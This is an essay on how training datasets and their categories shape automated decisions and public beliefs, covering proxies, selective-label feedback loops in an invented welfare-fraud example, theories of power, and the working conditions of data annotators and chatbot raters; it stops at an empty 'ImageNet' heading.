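# Datasets as instruments of power: how training data shape automated decisions and people's picture of the world

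## What a dataset is and how it comes to decide about people

A dataset is a collection of records that someone has selected and arranged for a use. Examples include a tax register, a folder of labeled photographs, and the mass of web pages from which a company builds a chatbot. Organizations have long used such collections to decide about people. In 1693 Edmond Halley tabulated births and deaths in one small town to estimate life expectancy, which helped sellers price investments that paid a yearly sum until the buyer died. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022), a textbook that tells this history, calls the reasoning behind such decisions a "leap of faith" because the institution assumes that one person will follow a pattern it found in many others.

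Machine learning has made that leap easy and common. A programmer no longer has to write the rule that connects, say, a job history to a loan decision, but can supply examples and have software search for a rule that fits them. The rules it can find depend on what the examples contain.

### Records, features, labels and proxies

Most datasets about people are tables. Each row is a record of one person, household or claim. Each column is a feature, a property that somebody chose to write down, such as age, rent or district. In many tables, one column holds the label, the answer a model should learn to predict: "fraud" or "no fraud", "smiling" or "not smiling".

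Choices about what to record shape a dataset before any computing starts. Ciston (2025), in a field guide for people who work with datasets, gives the example of an infrared camera pointed at faces. It captures heat but not eye color, and no later analysis can recover the eye color. The categories on government forms also limit what is recorded. Ciston cites a study of European migration records that found some countries used finer categories than others for "education level" or "marital status", so the same migrant would have different records in different countries.

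Often an office wants to know something that no one can record, so it uses a proxy. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) lists several: income for socioeconomic status, changes in pupils' test scores for teacher quality, and a new arrest within two years for reoffending. Each involves an assumption. Arrests, for example, depend on where the police look as well as on what people do. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes the use of past salary as a proxy for "employee quality" in hiring, which makes someone whom earlier employers underpaid look like a worse worker. Even a simple quantity can be recorded incorrectly. Jacobs and Wallach cite a British benefits system that added up wages over a rolling month, so £1,000 paychecks on March 30 and April 29 could count as a monthly wage of £2,000.

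A bad proxy does the most damage when it is used as the label, because a model fits all of its predictions to the label but may give little weight to one faulty feature.

### From training to a threshold

To train a model, the programmer picks a type of formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. A procedure runs the formula on the training data, compares each result with the label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch. After many rounds the procedure stops, and the formula with its final weights is the model. The programmer then tries the model on test data, which are records kept out of the training, to see whether the pattern holds for new cases.

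A good test result means that the model agrees with the labels, but the labels themselves may be wrong. In one task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated business data, an agent had to find the thieves among 308 couriers whom the company's risk software had warned. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed a recommendation in its instructions and used the company's past enforcement decisions as labels. Its model scored .932 against them, which means that it ranks a random courier labeled a thief above a random courier labeled honest about 93% of the time. But the enforcement history was reliable in one direction only, so the score measures agreement with past enforcement and may be weak evidence of how well the model detects theft.

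What comes out of a model of this kind is usually a score. Write Y = 1 for a fraudulent claim and X for its features. The ideal score is then

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the share of frauds among all claims that have the features x. A score does nothing to anybody until an office picks a threshold at which it acts. Barocas and colleagues explain that the threshold should follow from the costs of the two possible mistakes, and the arithmetic is short. If a needless check costs c and a missed fraud costs m, checking pays when r × m is larger than (1 − r) × c, that is, when

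r > c / (c + m).

The threshold is one half if the office considers a missed fraud and a needless check equally bad, and 1% if it considers the missed fraud 99 times worse. The table has no column for c or m, so somebody has to set them. The distress of an honest household under investigation counts only if the office chooses to include it in c.

Automated decision-making means using a model's output to decide, or largely decide, how a person is treated. Some software applies rules that officials wrote by hand or imitates the past judgments of human graders, but the scores discussed here predict an outcome from records. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, Britain's welfare department has run such a tool on requests for advance payments since about 2022, and staff review the claimants who score above a threshold. However, the department said in an answer that UK Parliament published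 as *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation.

### Two districts

A table can be skewed even if inspectors never make a false entry, as an invented case shows. A welfare office serves districts A and B, each with 5,000 households, all of which claim a benefit. In each district, 500 households (10%) have claims that contain fraud, but nobody in the office knows this. Inspectors check 750 households in A and 250 in B, perhaps because the branch in A is larger. They pick households at random within each district and recognize every fraud they meet.

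| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Actual frauds | 500 | 500 |
| Households checked | 750 | 250 |
| Frauds recorded | 75 | 25 |
| Fraud rate if unchecked households count as honest | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Fraud rate among checked households only | 10% | 10% |

An analyst preparing the training data has to decide what to do with the 9,000 households that nobody checked. The easy choice is to label them "no fraud", since their files contain no evidence of it. That labels 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent households as honest and gives recorded fraud rates of 1.5% in A and 0.5% in B. A model with district as its only feature will rate A three times as risky as B. If the analyst drops the unchecked households instead, the recorded rate is 10% in both districts.

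Now suppose the office keeps the model that rates A three times as risky as B, and divides next year's 1,000 checks in proportion to its scores. District A gets 1,000 × 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 750 checks and B gets 250. Inspectors find 75 frauds in A and 25 in B. The analyst labels the new records in the same way and gets the same rates as last year. This would happen with any initial split, because the recorded rate in each district is 10% of its checks divided by 5,000, so the scores are always in the same ratio as the checks that produced them. An office that had started with 600 checks in A and 400 in B would have stayed at 600 and 400.

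A hard threshold widens the gap between A and B. If the office checks only where the score is above 1%, all 1,000 checks go to A, inspectors find 100 frauds there, and the next table has a rate of 2% for A and zero for B. Even under the milder proportional rule, an honest household has a 15% chance of being investigated each year in A and a 5% chance in B.

Researchers call the underlying difficulty the selective labels problem. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) defines it as a situation where an outcome is visible only if somebody made the decision that reveals it. For example, a lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) reports instances in medical diagnosis, child welfare, policing, hiring and financial auditing, among other fields. *Hidden Tails* (2026) constructs an extreme example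 with two regions. In the region with 82% of the population, a bad outcome never happens, and observers see 95% of cases. In the region with the other 18%, it always happens, and observers see 4% of cases. If a model always predicts that nothing bad will happen, its average error over the 15% of cases where it does worst is about 6% among the observed cases, but 100% in the whole population.

Dropping the unchecked households repairs the two-district table, but only because the inspectors chose at random within each district. Had those in B followed tip-offs and found 50 frauds in 250 checks, the checked-only rate would be 20%, twice the true rate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies insurers who learn only from the claims they investigate. In its simulations, always investigating the claims with the highest predicted risk could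 leave the model permanently wrong. The same would happen in the invented case if B's 250 checks had by chance found only 20 frauds. B's rate would stand at 8%, every later check would go to A, and the office would get no new evidence from B to correct the figure. Choosing claims at random, with a higher chance for higher scores, appeared to recover the true pattern in the simulations. The proportional rule described earlier is similar, but it froze the skew because the analyst kept the unchecked households in the data.

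### Models that generate

The models discussed so far sort people, while chatbots and image generators produce text or pictures and are trained on far more data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training. Developers and data workers (people paid to collect, clean, label or rate data) gather and filter material from across the internet. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, using a procedure that adjusts its weights whenever it makes mistakes. A text model usually learns to predict the next piece of a passage, so that next piece serves as the label. In post-training, developers refine the model further, partly by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. The public learns little about the training data of most advanced models.

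A generated paragraph has its effect through the people who read it, without placing anyone above or below a threshold. In their textbook, Barocas and colleagues describe a test in which older translation software translated English sentences about occupations into Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, and back into English. The software had to supply "he" or "she", and two things almost perfectly predicted its choice: the share of women in the occupation and the habit in English texts of writing "he" when the gender is unknown. The textbook uses the researcher Kate Crawford's terms to distinguish allocative harm, the loss of an opportunity or a resource such as a loan, from representational harm, the reinforcement of a group's low standing, as when stereotypes spread.

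People also use text generators to sort job applicants. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on pairs of résumés constructed so that one candidate was better qualified. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs. Many others did worse, and when two candidates were equally qualified, the models did not reliably abstain from choosing. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of four models with 210 résumés and 14 job descriptions, found that the order of the résumés in a pair significantly affected which one the model selected. An employer who works this way has no hiring dataset to inspect, and the training data behind the choice belong to the developer.

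### Power in three senses

Calling a dataset an instrument of power means more than saying that it has effects. The political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three senses in which some people have power over others, each covering something the previous one leaves out.

Power can mean winning an open conflict. Robert Dahl studied this kind of power in the American city of New Haven by asking whose preferences won on the key issues. In the invented welfare office, inspectors exercise it when they investigate a household despite its objections.

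Power can also mean setting the agenda. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued against Dahl that some grievances never become open conflicts, because those in charge choose which issues come up for decision. The office's table has a column for fraud, but if it has none for benefits the office wrongly failed to pay, nobody can train a model to find those, and the question of sending 1,000 inspectors to look for them may never come up.

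Lukes added the shaping of beliefs. People may accept an arrangement because others have influenced, sometimes unintentionally, what they think and want. If the office publishes its rates of 1.5% and 0.5%, residents of both districts may come to see A as the dishonest one, and people in A may think they deserve the extra checks.

This third sense is the hardest to test, because engineered consent can look exactly like freely given consent. The anthropologist James Scott doubted that engineered consent is common. His studies of slavery and serfdom describe people who pretended to agree in public and resisted in secret. So when data subjects, the people the records describe, don't complain, they may agree, they may have been misled, or they may think complaining is useless or dangerous.

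### Three views of the same table

Scholars who accept every number in the two-district example still disagree about what is wrong with it. On the measurement view, the problem is errors in the labels, which an analyst can find, measure and largely correct with random checks and better rules for missing data. Scholars who take the power view focus on who could impose their categories and interests through the table. They ask why the office records claimants' fraud but not its own underpayments, and why households had no part in that decision. On the institutional view, the table matters less than the office that uses it. Managers sent three times as many inspectors to district A before any model existed, and they could cut benefits or harass claimants just as easily with a perfect dataset.

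## The argument that datasets mediate conversation, negotiation and action

The view that datasets are instruments of power depends on the argument that they mediate between people. A dataset mediates when it shapes how people deal with each other, as a form shapes the application someone writes on it. According to this argument, datasets limit what people can discuss, set the terms on which they bargain and supply the facts on which they act.

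No single author makes the whole argument. Engineers who build search tools for the text used to train language models come closest. *Spacerini* (Akiki, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) argues that people have to explore such text by reading it, because some of what matters is "impenetrable to quantitative analyses alone". *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) calls for that reading to become an essential step in building a model. Neither paper explains how a dataset would affect a conversation or a negotiation, but anthropologists, sociologists of science and writers on law have supplied those parts separately.

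### What categories let people say

California's forestry and fire agency, CalFIRE, publishes a list of the wildfires that government bodies recorded from 1878 to 2017. Each fire has one of 19 cause codes. In a university course described in *Ethnographies of Datasets* (Poirier, 2020), a student, Aishwarya Asthana, counted the fires under each code. Lightning had 1,543 and campfires had 184, while the largest group, 6,367 fires, had no known cause. The last code, "Illegal Alien Campfire", had four fires.

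A category lets people count a group of events and cite the total. CalFIRE's code 19 covers wildfires caused by undocumented immigrants' campfires, so anyone can cite an official figure for them. Nobody can do that for fires caused by hunters' or tourists' campfires, because CalFIRE files those with everyone else's under code 4.

Poirier later distinguished three ways of reading a dataset, which *CREDAL* (Fletcher, Nahurna and colleagues, 2025), a paper on applying literary close reading to data, summarizes. A denotative reading establishes what the entries literally mean. Even this takes care with the wildfire data. The codes split campfires into two groups, 188 fires in all, and for each of those 188 about 34 fires have an unknown cause. If investigators had identified the cause of even a few more, the order of the rare causes could change. The data therefore don't settle whether illegal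 alien campfires were the least frequent cause of fires, as many students would have written early in the course. The count also lacks a starting date. If the agency added code 19 late, a total for 140 years makes such fires look rarer than they were during the years the code was in use.

A connotative reading traces where the categories came from and who wanted them. CalFIRE's documentation covers the history of the records and some inconsistencies in the mapped fire perimeters, but it doesn't explain why the list has a code 19. Poirier found an explanation of sorts elsewhere, in more than two decades of people in California blaming wildfires on undocumented immigrants for political ends. *Data Semiotics*, a lab exercise that uses the same three readings, has students find out when the official US definition of poverty changed, who prompted the change, and how it affected the numbers.

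A deconstructive reading looks for what the categories leave out. To use code 19, an investigator has to know the immigration status of whoever lit the fire, and that person may be long gone. The code gives the investigator no way to record doubt. It also puts fires that may have started the same way, from a campfire left burning, into different categories, which draws attention away from anything that would prevent such fires regardless of who lit them.

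The case shows that a category can make a claim available. It is weaker evidence that the dataset changed what anybody said, because the accusation may have come before the code. Four fires also give little support to anyone who wants to blame immigrants. An opponent could cite the same figure as a rebuttal, so the category introduced a topic without determining the conclusion.

A table's structure can restrict discussion even when none of its labels is offensive. Fletcher and colleagues give the example of a table in which each person has a name, a date of birth and one race from a fixed list of five. Someone with a Japanese mother and a white father has to leave out one parent's race. They then ask whether race belongs in a person's row at all. If race is something people assign to each other, it would fit better as a link between two people. An analyst whose table stores race in each person's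 row can compare incomes by race, but can't find out who classified whom, or whether two officials classified the same person differently.

### Bargaining over a shared record

In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer asked how people work together when they disagree about what the work is for. They studied the early decades of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how environments drive evolution. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to record Californian wildlife before it vanished, and the trappers who supplied animals often wanted money.

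Star and Griesemer argue that "boundary objects" let the groups work together. These objects are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, yet stable enough for everyone to recognize them as the same thing. They allowed the groups to agree on a record without agreeing on a goal. For example, a trapper with no interest in evolution could write on a specimen's label where and when he caught the animal, and Grinnell could use that information whatever the trapper's reasons for recording it.

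Grinnell, however, wrote the rules for collecting and labeling. Whatever else a trapper knew about the animals reached the scientists only if the rules required it. A shared record can therefore favor one party even when everyone joins willingly and benefits.

The North American Breeding Bird Survey, which another of Poirier's students examined, works in much the same way. Volunteers drive about 4,100 roadside routes and count every bird they see or hear in three minutes at each stop. They count around June, start half an hour before sunrise and avoid fog, rain and wind. These rules let strangers combine their counts. But because the routes follow roads, the survey is a poor source of data on birds that live far from them, so anyone arguing for those birds' protection starts with less evidence.

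Police chiefs, mayors and campaigners can disagree about much else and still argue from the same crime counts, which the FBI compiles under its own definitions. Poirier's students found two rules that have large effects on these counts. Under the "hierarchy rule", an incident involving several offenses counts only as the most serious one, so a theft committed during a robbery isn't counted as a theft. The second rule was the FBI's definition of "forcible rape", which from 1927 covered only female victims and required physical force. The number of recorded rapes rose when a new definition based on consent was applied to the data in 2014.

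Before that change, a group asking for money to support male victims had to negotiate with an official count that was zero by definition. It could bring other evidence but had to find and defend it, while its opponents could simply cite the FBI. Poirier doesn't describe a budget dispute that depended on the figure, but the example shows that a definition can settle part of a dispute before the parties meet.

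The party that defines a record doesn't always keep control of it. The United States has both an official and a supplemental poverty measure, so people who dislike the first can argue from the second. In the invented welfare office example, residents of district A have a harder time. They can accept the recorded fraud rates and still plead for fewer inspections, or they can reject the table, but then they need other figures, and the office holds the only files.

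### Records that somebody acts on

McDonald and Gansky (2023) argue in *Data as Representation* that people mostly use data to assert a fact where the assertion will influence what someone does. Lawyers call this a representation. A witness makes one in court, and so does a hospital that chooses a treatment based on a test result. On their account, a decision-maker has to ask whether a record is accurate, what someone is asserting with it, and whether that person is in a position to assert it.

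The British benefits system that counted two monthly paychecks as one month's wage shows why the first question matters. Both payslips were correct, so an official looking for a false entry would not have found one. But the system combined them into a claim that neither the worker nor the employer had made.

Calls to the police about domestic violence raise the same problem. Laura Cruz, one of Poirier's students, pointed out that people call more often where they trust the police, so a county whose officers respond well may record more calls than one whose officers don't. Although every call in the table is real, a state that used the table to rank counties by how much violence occurs in them could penalize the police forces that victims trust most.

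McDonald and Gansky find that courts and other high-stakes settings mostly accept three grounds for asserting a fact: the speaker represents the interests of the person concerned, has relevant expertise, or observed the facts directly. In the invented office, an analyst filled an empty column by labelling the 9,000 unchecked households "no fraud", and none of these grounds supports that label. A model will still treat each of those labels exactly like one that an inspector confirmed by visiting the household.

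McDonald and Gansky blame long supply chains for much of this. Data may pass through several companies, none of which promises that the data are fit for a given decision, and knowledge of their limits gets lost on the way. Courts deal with this by applying their rules when a lawyer tries to use a piece of evidence, whatever its origin, and by letting the other side confront the source. McDonald and Gansky want similar safeguards for data used in other high-stakes decisions.

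Their paper argues by analogy with law and doesn't study what officials do when they receive a record. The analogy supports the power view by explaining how a table can lead to action, but it also places responsibility on the person who uses the table, as the institutional view would.

### Official statistics as a form of power

The idea that counting people is a way of governing them is much older than machine learning. Historians and philosophers developed it by studying censuses, forests and hospitals, and they disagreed about how counting governs people.

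Alain Desrosières, a French statistician and historian, argued in *The Politics of Large Numbers* (1993) that people have to agree to treat different things as equivalent before they can count them. A dockworker without a ship to unload, a farmhand in winter and a clerk who has given up looking for a job are in different situations. "Unemployment" begins as a convention for adding some of them together. Once laws, benefit offices and newspapers rely on the convention, people can fight over it and plan around it. Desrosières thought unemployment was both conventional and real, so he wouldn't choose between calling statistics a mirror of society and calling them mere inventions.

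James Scott thought the danger lay in what a state does after it simplifies. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) begins with German foresters who measured woods by the timber they would yield, then planted forests to suit the measurement, in neat rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did badly because the foresters had cleared away much of what kept the soil healthy. Scott saw the same drive for "legibility" in land registers and permanent surnames, which made people easier to tax and conscript. But he didn't think registers alone caused disasters, which also required overconfident planners, a state willing to use force and a society too weak to resist.

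People, unlike trees, react to how they are classified. In the essay "Making Up People" (1986), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that new classifications create new ways to be a person. His best-known example is multiple personality, which doctors rarely diagnosed before the 1970s. As more American clinicians adopted the diagnosis, patients learned what to expect of it, their symptoms changed, and clinicians revised the description to match. Hacking called this a looping effect. It makes a label hard to check against the facts, since the label may have helped to produce them.

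Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) found that officials often turn to strict numerical rules when their position is weak. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed detailed cost-benefit rules for dams and river works largely because rival agencies, railroads and power companies kept challenging its projects. French state engineers also made calculations, but as members of a secure elite they could rely more on their own judgment. Numbers let officials who are open to challenge make decisions "without seeming to decide", and a welfare office worried about criticism can use a scoring model in the same way.

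Geoffrey Bowker and Star returned to classification in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). The book describes how officials in apartheid South Africa assigned every person to a racial category that determined where they could live and whom they could marry. The system disrupted the lives of people who didn't fit, sometimes placing members of one family in different categories. The book also describes nurses in Iowa who built their own classification of nursing work so that hospitals would see and value tasks missing from existing records. Even though the nurses made the classification themselves, it carried a risk for them, because a detailed list of tasks could also help managers monitor them. They therefore had to weigh how much of their work to make visible.

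Lisa Gitelman's collection *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013), which takes its title from a remark by Bowker, argues that someone must decide what counts as data before any can be collected. Ellen Gruber Garvey's chapter describes how American abolitionists clipped notices from Southern newspapers in the 1830s. Slaveholders had paid for these notices, which described the scars and brands of people who had escaped, so that others could catch them. Although the slaveholders had chosen what to record, the abolitionists used the notices as evidence of cruelty.

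### From official statistics to training data

When companies began to hold more records about people than many governments did, scholars applied these arguments to company data. In "Critical Questions for Big Data" (2012), danah boyd and Kate Crawford attacked the belief that very large datasets no longer need interpretation. They pointed out that a collection of tweets is not a sample of the public, because some people have several accounts, some accounts are automated, and many users read without posting. They also warned that by deciding who may study its data, a company influences which questions researchers can ask. In 2014 the geographers Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher called for a "critical data studies", which became the field's name. The same year, Rob Kitchin and Tracey Lauriault proposed that the field study the whole "assemblage" around a dataset, including the laws, budgets,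 software and staff that produce it.

Machine learning gave one group's choices a new way to spread. *Bringing the People Back In* (2020) treats datasets as infrastructure. Training data determine what a model learns, and researchers come to judge each other's work by public test sets. A category that one team chose for convenience can then define the problem for people outside that team. *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (Miceli, Posada and Yang, 2021) extends the criticism to the firms that hire data workers.

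One large project tried to act on the criticism. BigScience brought together volunteers from 38 countries to build ROOTS, a text collection of 1.6 terabytes, and to train a multilingual language model on it. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, describe an ethical charter, some 30 working groups and a rule that decisions needed consensus. They reject the popular belief that data give a value-free picture of the world, since people without internet access leave few traces in the data. Although the project was designed to share decisions, the schedule of the French public supercomputer it used limited the time for negotiation. The machine was available only for a fixed period, so the text had to be ready by then. Ideally the participants would have settled how to govern the data before looking for sources, but they had to do much of this work in parallel.

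### If everything mediates

A skeptic can accept all of this and still find it trivial, because language, telephones and the arrangement of chairs in a room also shape conversation. If everything mediates, we learn nothing specific about datasets by saying that they do too.

The sociologist Bruno Latour distinguished intermediaries from mediators. An intermediary passes things on unchanged, so anyone who knows what went in can predict what comes out, while a mediator alters what it carries. Whether a dataset is one or the other depends on the case. As a rough test, a dataset is a mediator if changing the record, while the people and events stay the same, would let someone say, settle or do something different.

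The wage example passes easily. If the second payslip had been dated a day later, it could have fallen into the next month's total and halved the recorded income, though the worker would have earned the same amount. The FBI's rape figures also pass, since the new definition added previously excluded cases. The wildfire code passes less clearly, because if CalFIRE merged code 19 into code 4, the official count would disappear, but campaigners could still blame immigrants without it.

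Datasets also differ from chairs and telephones in how little they can adapt. A clerk can write a complicated answer in the margin of a form, but a fixed list has no place for an answer that nobody planned for. A model trained on the list will repeat the omission in every later case, perhaps in offices where nobody has seen the original form. So the skeptic is right about the bare claim that datasets mediate. The defensible claims are narrower, and each specifies a choice someone could have made differently and what would have changed.

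### Instruments that nobody aimed

A different objection is that the word "instrument" implies a user with a purpose. South Africa's officials meant their racial register to separate people, but the analyst who marked 9,000 unchecked households as honest probably just wanted a file without gaps. Calling the analyst's table an instrument of power seems to imply a plot, when the analyst was only hasty.

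Langdon Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) describes a mechanical tomato harvester, developed by University of California researchers, that was too expensive for small farms. Many small growers gave up, and thousands of farmworkers lost their jobs. Winner thought this happened because the research had for years followed a pattern of interests that favored large growers, not because anyone had planned it. Such interests can also shape which datasets exist. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) cites the artist Mimi Onuoha, who collects examples of missing datasets and argues that these gaps aren't accidental, since powerful institutions may have no inclination to fill them. A welfare ministry, for example, can leave its own underpayments uncounted just because it has no reason to count them, without conspiring against claimants.

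Followers of Michel Foucault go further and do not attribute the power to any owner. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) borrows his term *dispositif*, which means an arrangement of ideas, habits and objects that work together. It examines the instructions that data workers receive, how they carry them out and the datasets that result, and finds power in the relations among these. On this view, the people who write the instructions, label the data and train the model can together impose a view of the world that none of them intended to impose.

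The drawback of this reply is that it's harder to say who should answer for a harm nobody intended. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) partly addresses this problem by separating kinds of responsibility, including one that concerns a person's character and another that concerns the regard they showed for others. An analyst can be a decent person who meant no harm and still have failed to ask what would happen to the households in district A. The paper therefore recommends that dataset makers keep records of their decisions, so that someone can later ask them to explain.

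The replies rebut the claim that power requires a plan, since people can gain from an arrangement, and defend it, without having designed it. They defend the word "instrument" less well. The word suits the South African register very well, but it is a weaker fit for a collection of web pages when the builders took the text mainly because it was easy to get, as Akiki and colleagues say of much corporate research.

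## The view that the problem is power and not bias

In 2015 Facebook canceled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous people in North America because its software flagged names with several words or unusual capital letters as fake. Miceli and colleagues open their case for the power view with this story. They accept that an engineer could reasonably blame training data with too few Indigenous names and suggest adding more, but they say this fix leaves open what a real name is, who decides that, and whether Facebook needs a real-name policy at all.

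### From a true value to whoever chooses it

Their argument starts with the meaning of "bias". In statistics, an estimate is biased if it misses the true value on average:

bias = average estimate − true value.

Nobody can calculate this without a true value. The invented welfare office has one, the 500 fraudulent claims in each district, so we can tell that its recorded rates are too low. A "real name" has no true value until someone picks a standard. It could be the name on an identity card, the name a person's friends use, or the name an elder gave them.

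The number of errors depends on the standard used to count them. Suppose the software rejects the names on 100 accounts, of which 60 match the owner's identity card and 90 are what the owner's friends call them. The software made 60 mistakes by the first standard and 90 by the second, and more training data can't show which figure is right. Whoever picks the standard decides how biased the software looks and which users have a valid complaint. Miceli and colleagues conclude that we should ask who was able to choose the standard, including when an engineer promises a "debiased" system.

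The argument works well for race, gender, "offensive" language and other categories that people define by convention. Miceli and colleagues go further and claim that data never represent an absolute truth, which weakens their case. If no record could be false, the worker whose two paychecks the British benefits system counted as one month's wage could say only that he disagreed with the record, not that it was wrong.

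Even the Facebook case only partly supports the power view. Chris Cox, then a Facebook executive, wrote in 2014 that users were supposed to go by the name they use in real life and had never been required to use a legal name. By that standard, many of the rejections were errors, and better training data would have been a proper fix. The power view applies better to the rest of the arrangement, in which Facebook wrote the standard, built the software that applied it and judged the appeals, while users had to prove who they were.

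### Studying up

In 1972 the anthropologist Laura Nader complained that her colleagues mostly studied people with little power and seldom the people who governed or employed them. She urged anthropologists to "study up". Chelsea Barabas and colleagues brought the phrase into research on algorithms in 2020. American courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial. Barabas's group built a mock score that instead predicted which judges would set bail that defendants couldn't afford.

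A researcher studying up in the welfare office would ask who assigned 750 inspection visits to district A, who ordered the table and what the managers hoped to gain from it, instead of asking what fraudulent households have in common. *Bringing the People Back In* proposes the same shift in attention, from the people in a dataset to the people who made it. Its research program covers how makers justify their choices, how a dataset came about, how it came to be treated as authoritative and how data work is done now.

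In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton (2021) examined how the makers of 113 computer vision datasets justified their work. They coded what the accompanying publications explained, praised or left out. The makers tended to put efficiency ahead of care, universal categories ahead of ones that suit a particular place, and work on models ahead of work on data. They also presented themselves as impartial and rarely described their own standpoint. Only four of 63 papers reported whether the annotators who labelled the images were paid, and only five of 100 datasets with people in them came with any mention of an ethics review.

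When a dataset paper leaves out details about its annotators, people who use the dataset later can't find out who decided what the images show or under what conditions. The omission doesn't prove neglect, because conference papers have page limits and a team can pay its annotators without saying so.

For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators in 2022. One had helped to make C4, a huge collection of web text that Google researchers used to train a language model called T5. To remove pornography, the team dropped pages containing any word on a public list of "bad words" that the image company Shutterstock had compiled for its own purposes. The team left the list unchanged because editing it would have meant "putting our own beliefs" into the filter, so the filter applied Shutterstock's choices instead. Later research found that the filter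 disproportionately removed health pages for gay and transgender readers and text in minority dialects of English.

Few of the creators sounded powerful. The C4 creator said that none of the nine people on the T5 project was responsible for the dataset. Google's lawyers let them publish only instructions for rebuilding it, not the dataset itself. A researcher who filmed people assembling IKEA furniture had wanted as many women as men, but ran short of time and money and ended up with too many men. If these accounts are right, studying up has to look beyond the dataset's makers, because deadlines, employers and lawyers determine much of what they do. That may be hard, since people at private companies were generally reluctant to talk, which is why most of the 18 creators interviewed worked at universities and nonprofits.

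### Who settles what a picture shows

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, doubted that annotators have as much freedom to apply their own opinions as researchers often assume. Researchers who find errors in labels often blame annotators' opinions and propose to detect and correct them. In the summer of 2019, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two labeling companies. They interviewed 24 people at those companies, three larger labeling firms and a computer vision company in Berlin.

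The company in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, mostly from very poor neighborhoods, and paid its annotators the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia, Bulgaria, gave work to refugees and migrants from the Middle East and paid most of them by the picture. At both, an annotator who was unsure about a label asked a reviewer, who could pass the question up to a team leader, then the quality department, and finally the client, who had the final say. When the researchers asked what "quality" meant, nearly everyone said, in some form, that it meant doing what the client expects.

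In one project, annotators in Sofia labeled faces for a phone's photo software. The client told them by email to mark each face as male or female, put it in an age group and choose one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The annotators found this easy. Ali, who managed the project, was surprised that the researchers thought it might be hard to tell whether a stranger was over 65. No one is reported to have objected that the list had no separate entry for people from the Middle East, although about 98% of the company's workers came from there.

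On one job in Buenos Aires, the client gave no categories, so the team counting vehicles entering a gas station could sort them however it liked. The team soon wondered whether an SUV is a car and whether an ambulance needs its own class. Team members worried about what the client wanted, and Nati, the quality analyst, said they tried to guess what the client would value most. On an earlier job, a reviewer called Elisabeth had been certain of her reading of the instructions until the client rejected it, and she concluded, "I had been wrong all along."

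Her remark is the best evidence in the study that power can shape beliefs, as Lukes argued. But Elisabeth may have given up a sound judgment because the client was paying, or she may equally have misunderstood what the client needed. For a product that counts vehicles, the client is a reasonable authority on what to count. The study reports few open conflicts, because most annotators agreed with the labels they were told to use. Miceli and her coauthors read this agreement as a sign that the client's view had come to seem natural. James Scott would want to know what the annotators said to each other after work, since workers may hide their disagreement from employers.

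The fieldwork better supports a narrower claim, that correcting the "bias" of annotators means correcting the people with the least say. Clients wrote the categories and settled the doubtful cases, and neither company recorded who had decided what. In their later essay, Miceli and colleagues add that such workers can't easily object. On many platforms, a worker who departs from the instructions risks a ban. One worker, a retired Venezuelan woman called Melba, labeled data to supplement a pension worth a dollar a month. They also report that annotators in Argentina were proud of the job, which for many was the first desk job in their family, so low pay and tight control didn't necessarily make them feel exploited.

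### Rating what chatbots write

Much labeling work now consists of rating and correcting language models' answers. Because these ratings shape a model's post-training, the instructions given to raters help determine what counts as a good answer.

In December 2024 the news site TechCrunch reported on contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini through an outsourcing firm, GlobalLogic. They had been allowed to skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge, for example in coding or mathematics. Under new instructions, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. The raters thought this would make the ratings less accurate, and some had to assess answers about rare diseases. Unlike the workers in the gas station case, these raters knew the limits of their judgment, but the client's rule required them to rate the answers anyway.

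Varsha Bansal described the same workforce in the Guardian in September 2025. Pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for more specialized ones, far above the rates in Buenos Aires. One rater's time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, which had to cover reading, checking and scoring an answer of about 500 words. Raters who disagreed were supposed to reach a consensus in a meeting, but one said the more domineering person bullied the other into changing the score. A developer who sees only the final score can't tell whether the raters agreed or one was pressured.

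The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for a 2025 report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. A union has an interest in finding low pay, and the respondents were not a random sample.

AI companies also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade difficult answers, and these workers are in a much stronger position. Mercor, a firm that supplies them, said in October 2025 that it paid an average of more than $85 an hour. If dependence keeps data workers quiet, these specialists should challenge instructions more often and more successfully, though their higher pay alone doesn't show that they do.

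### ImageNet

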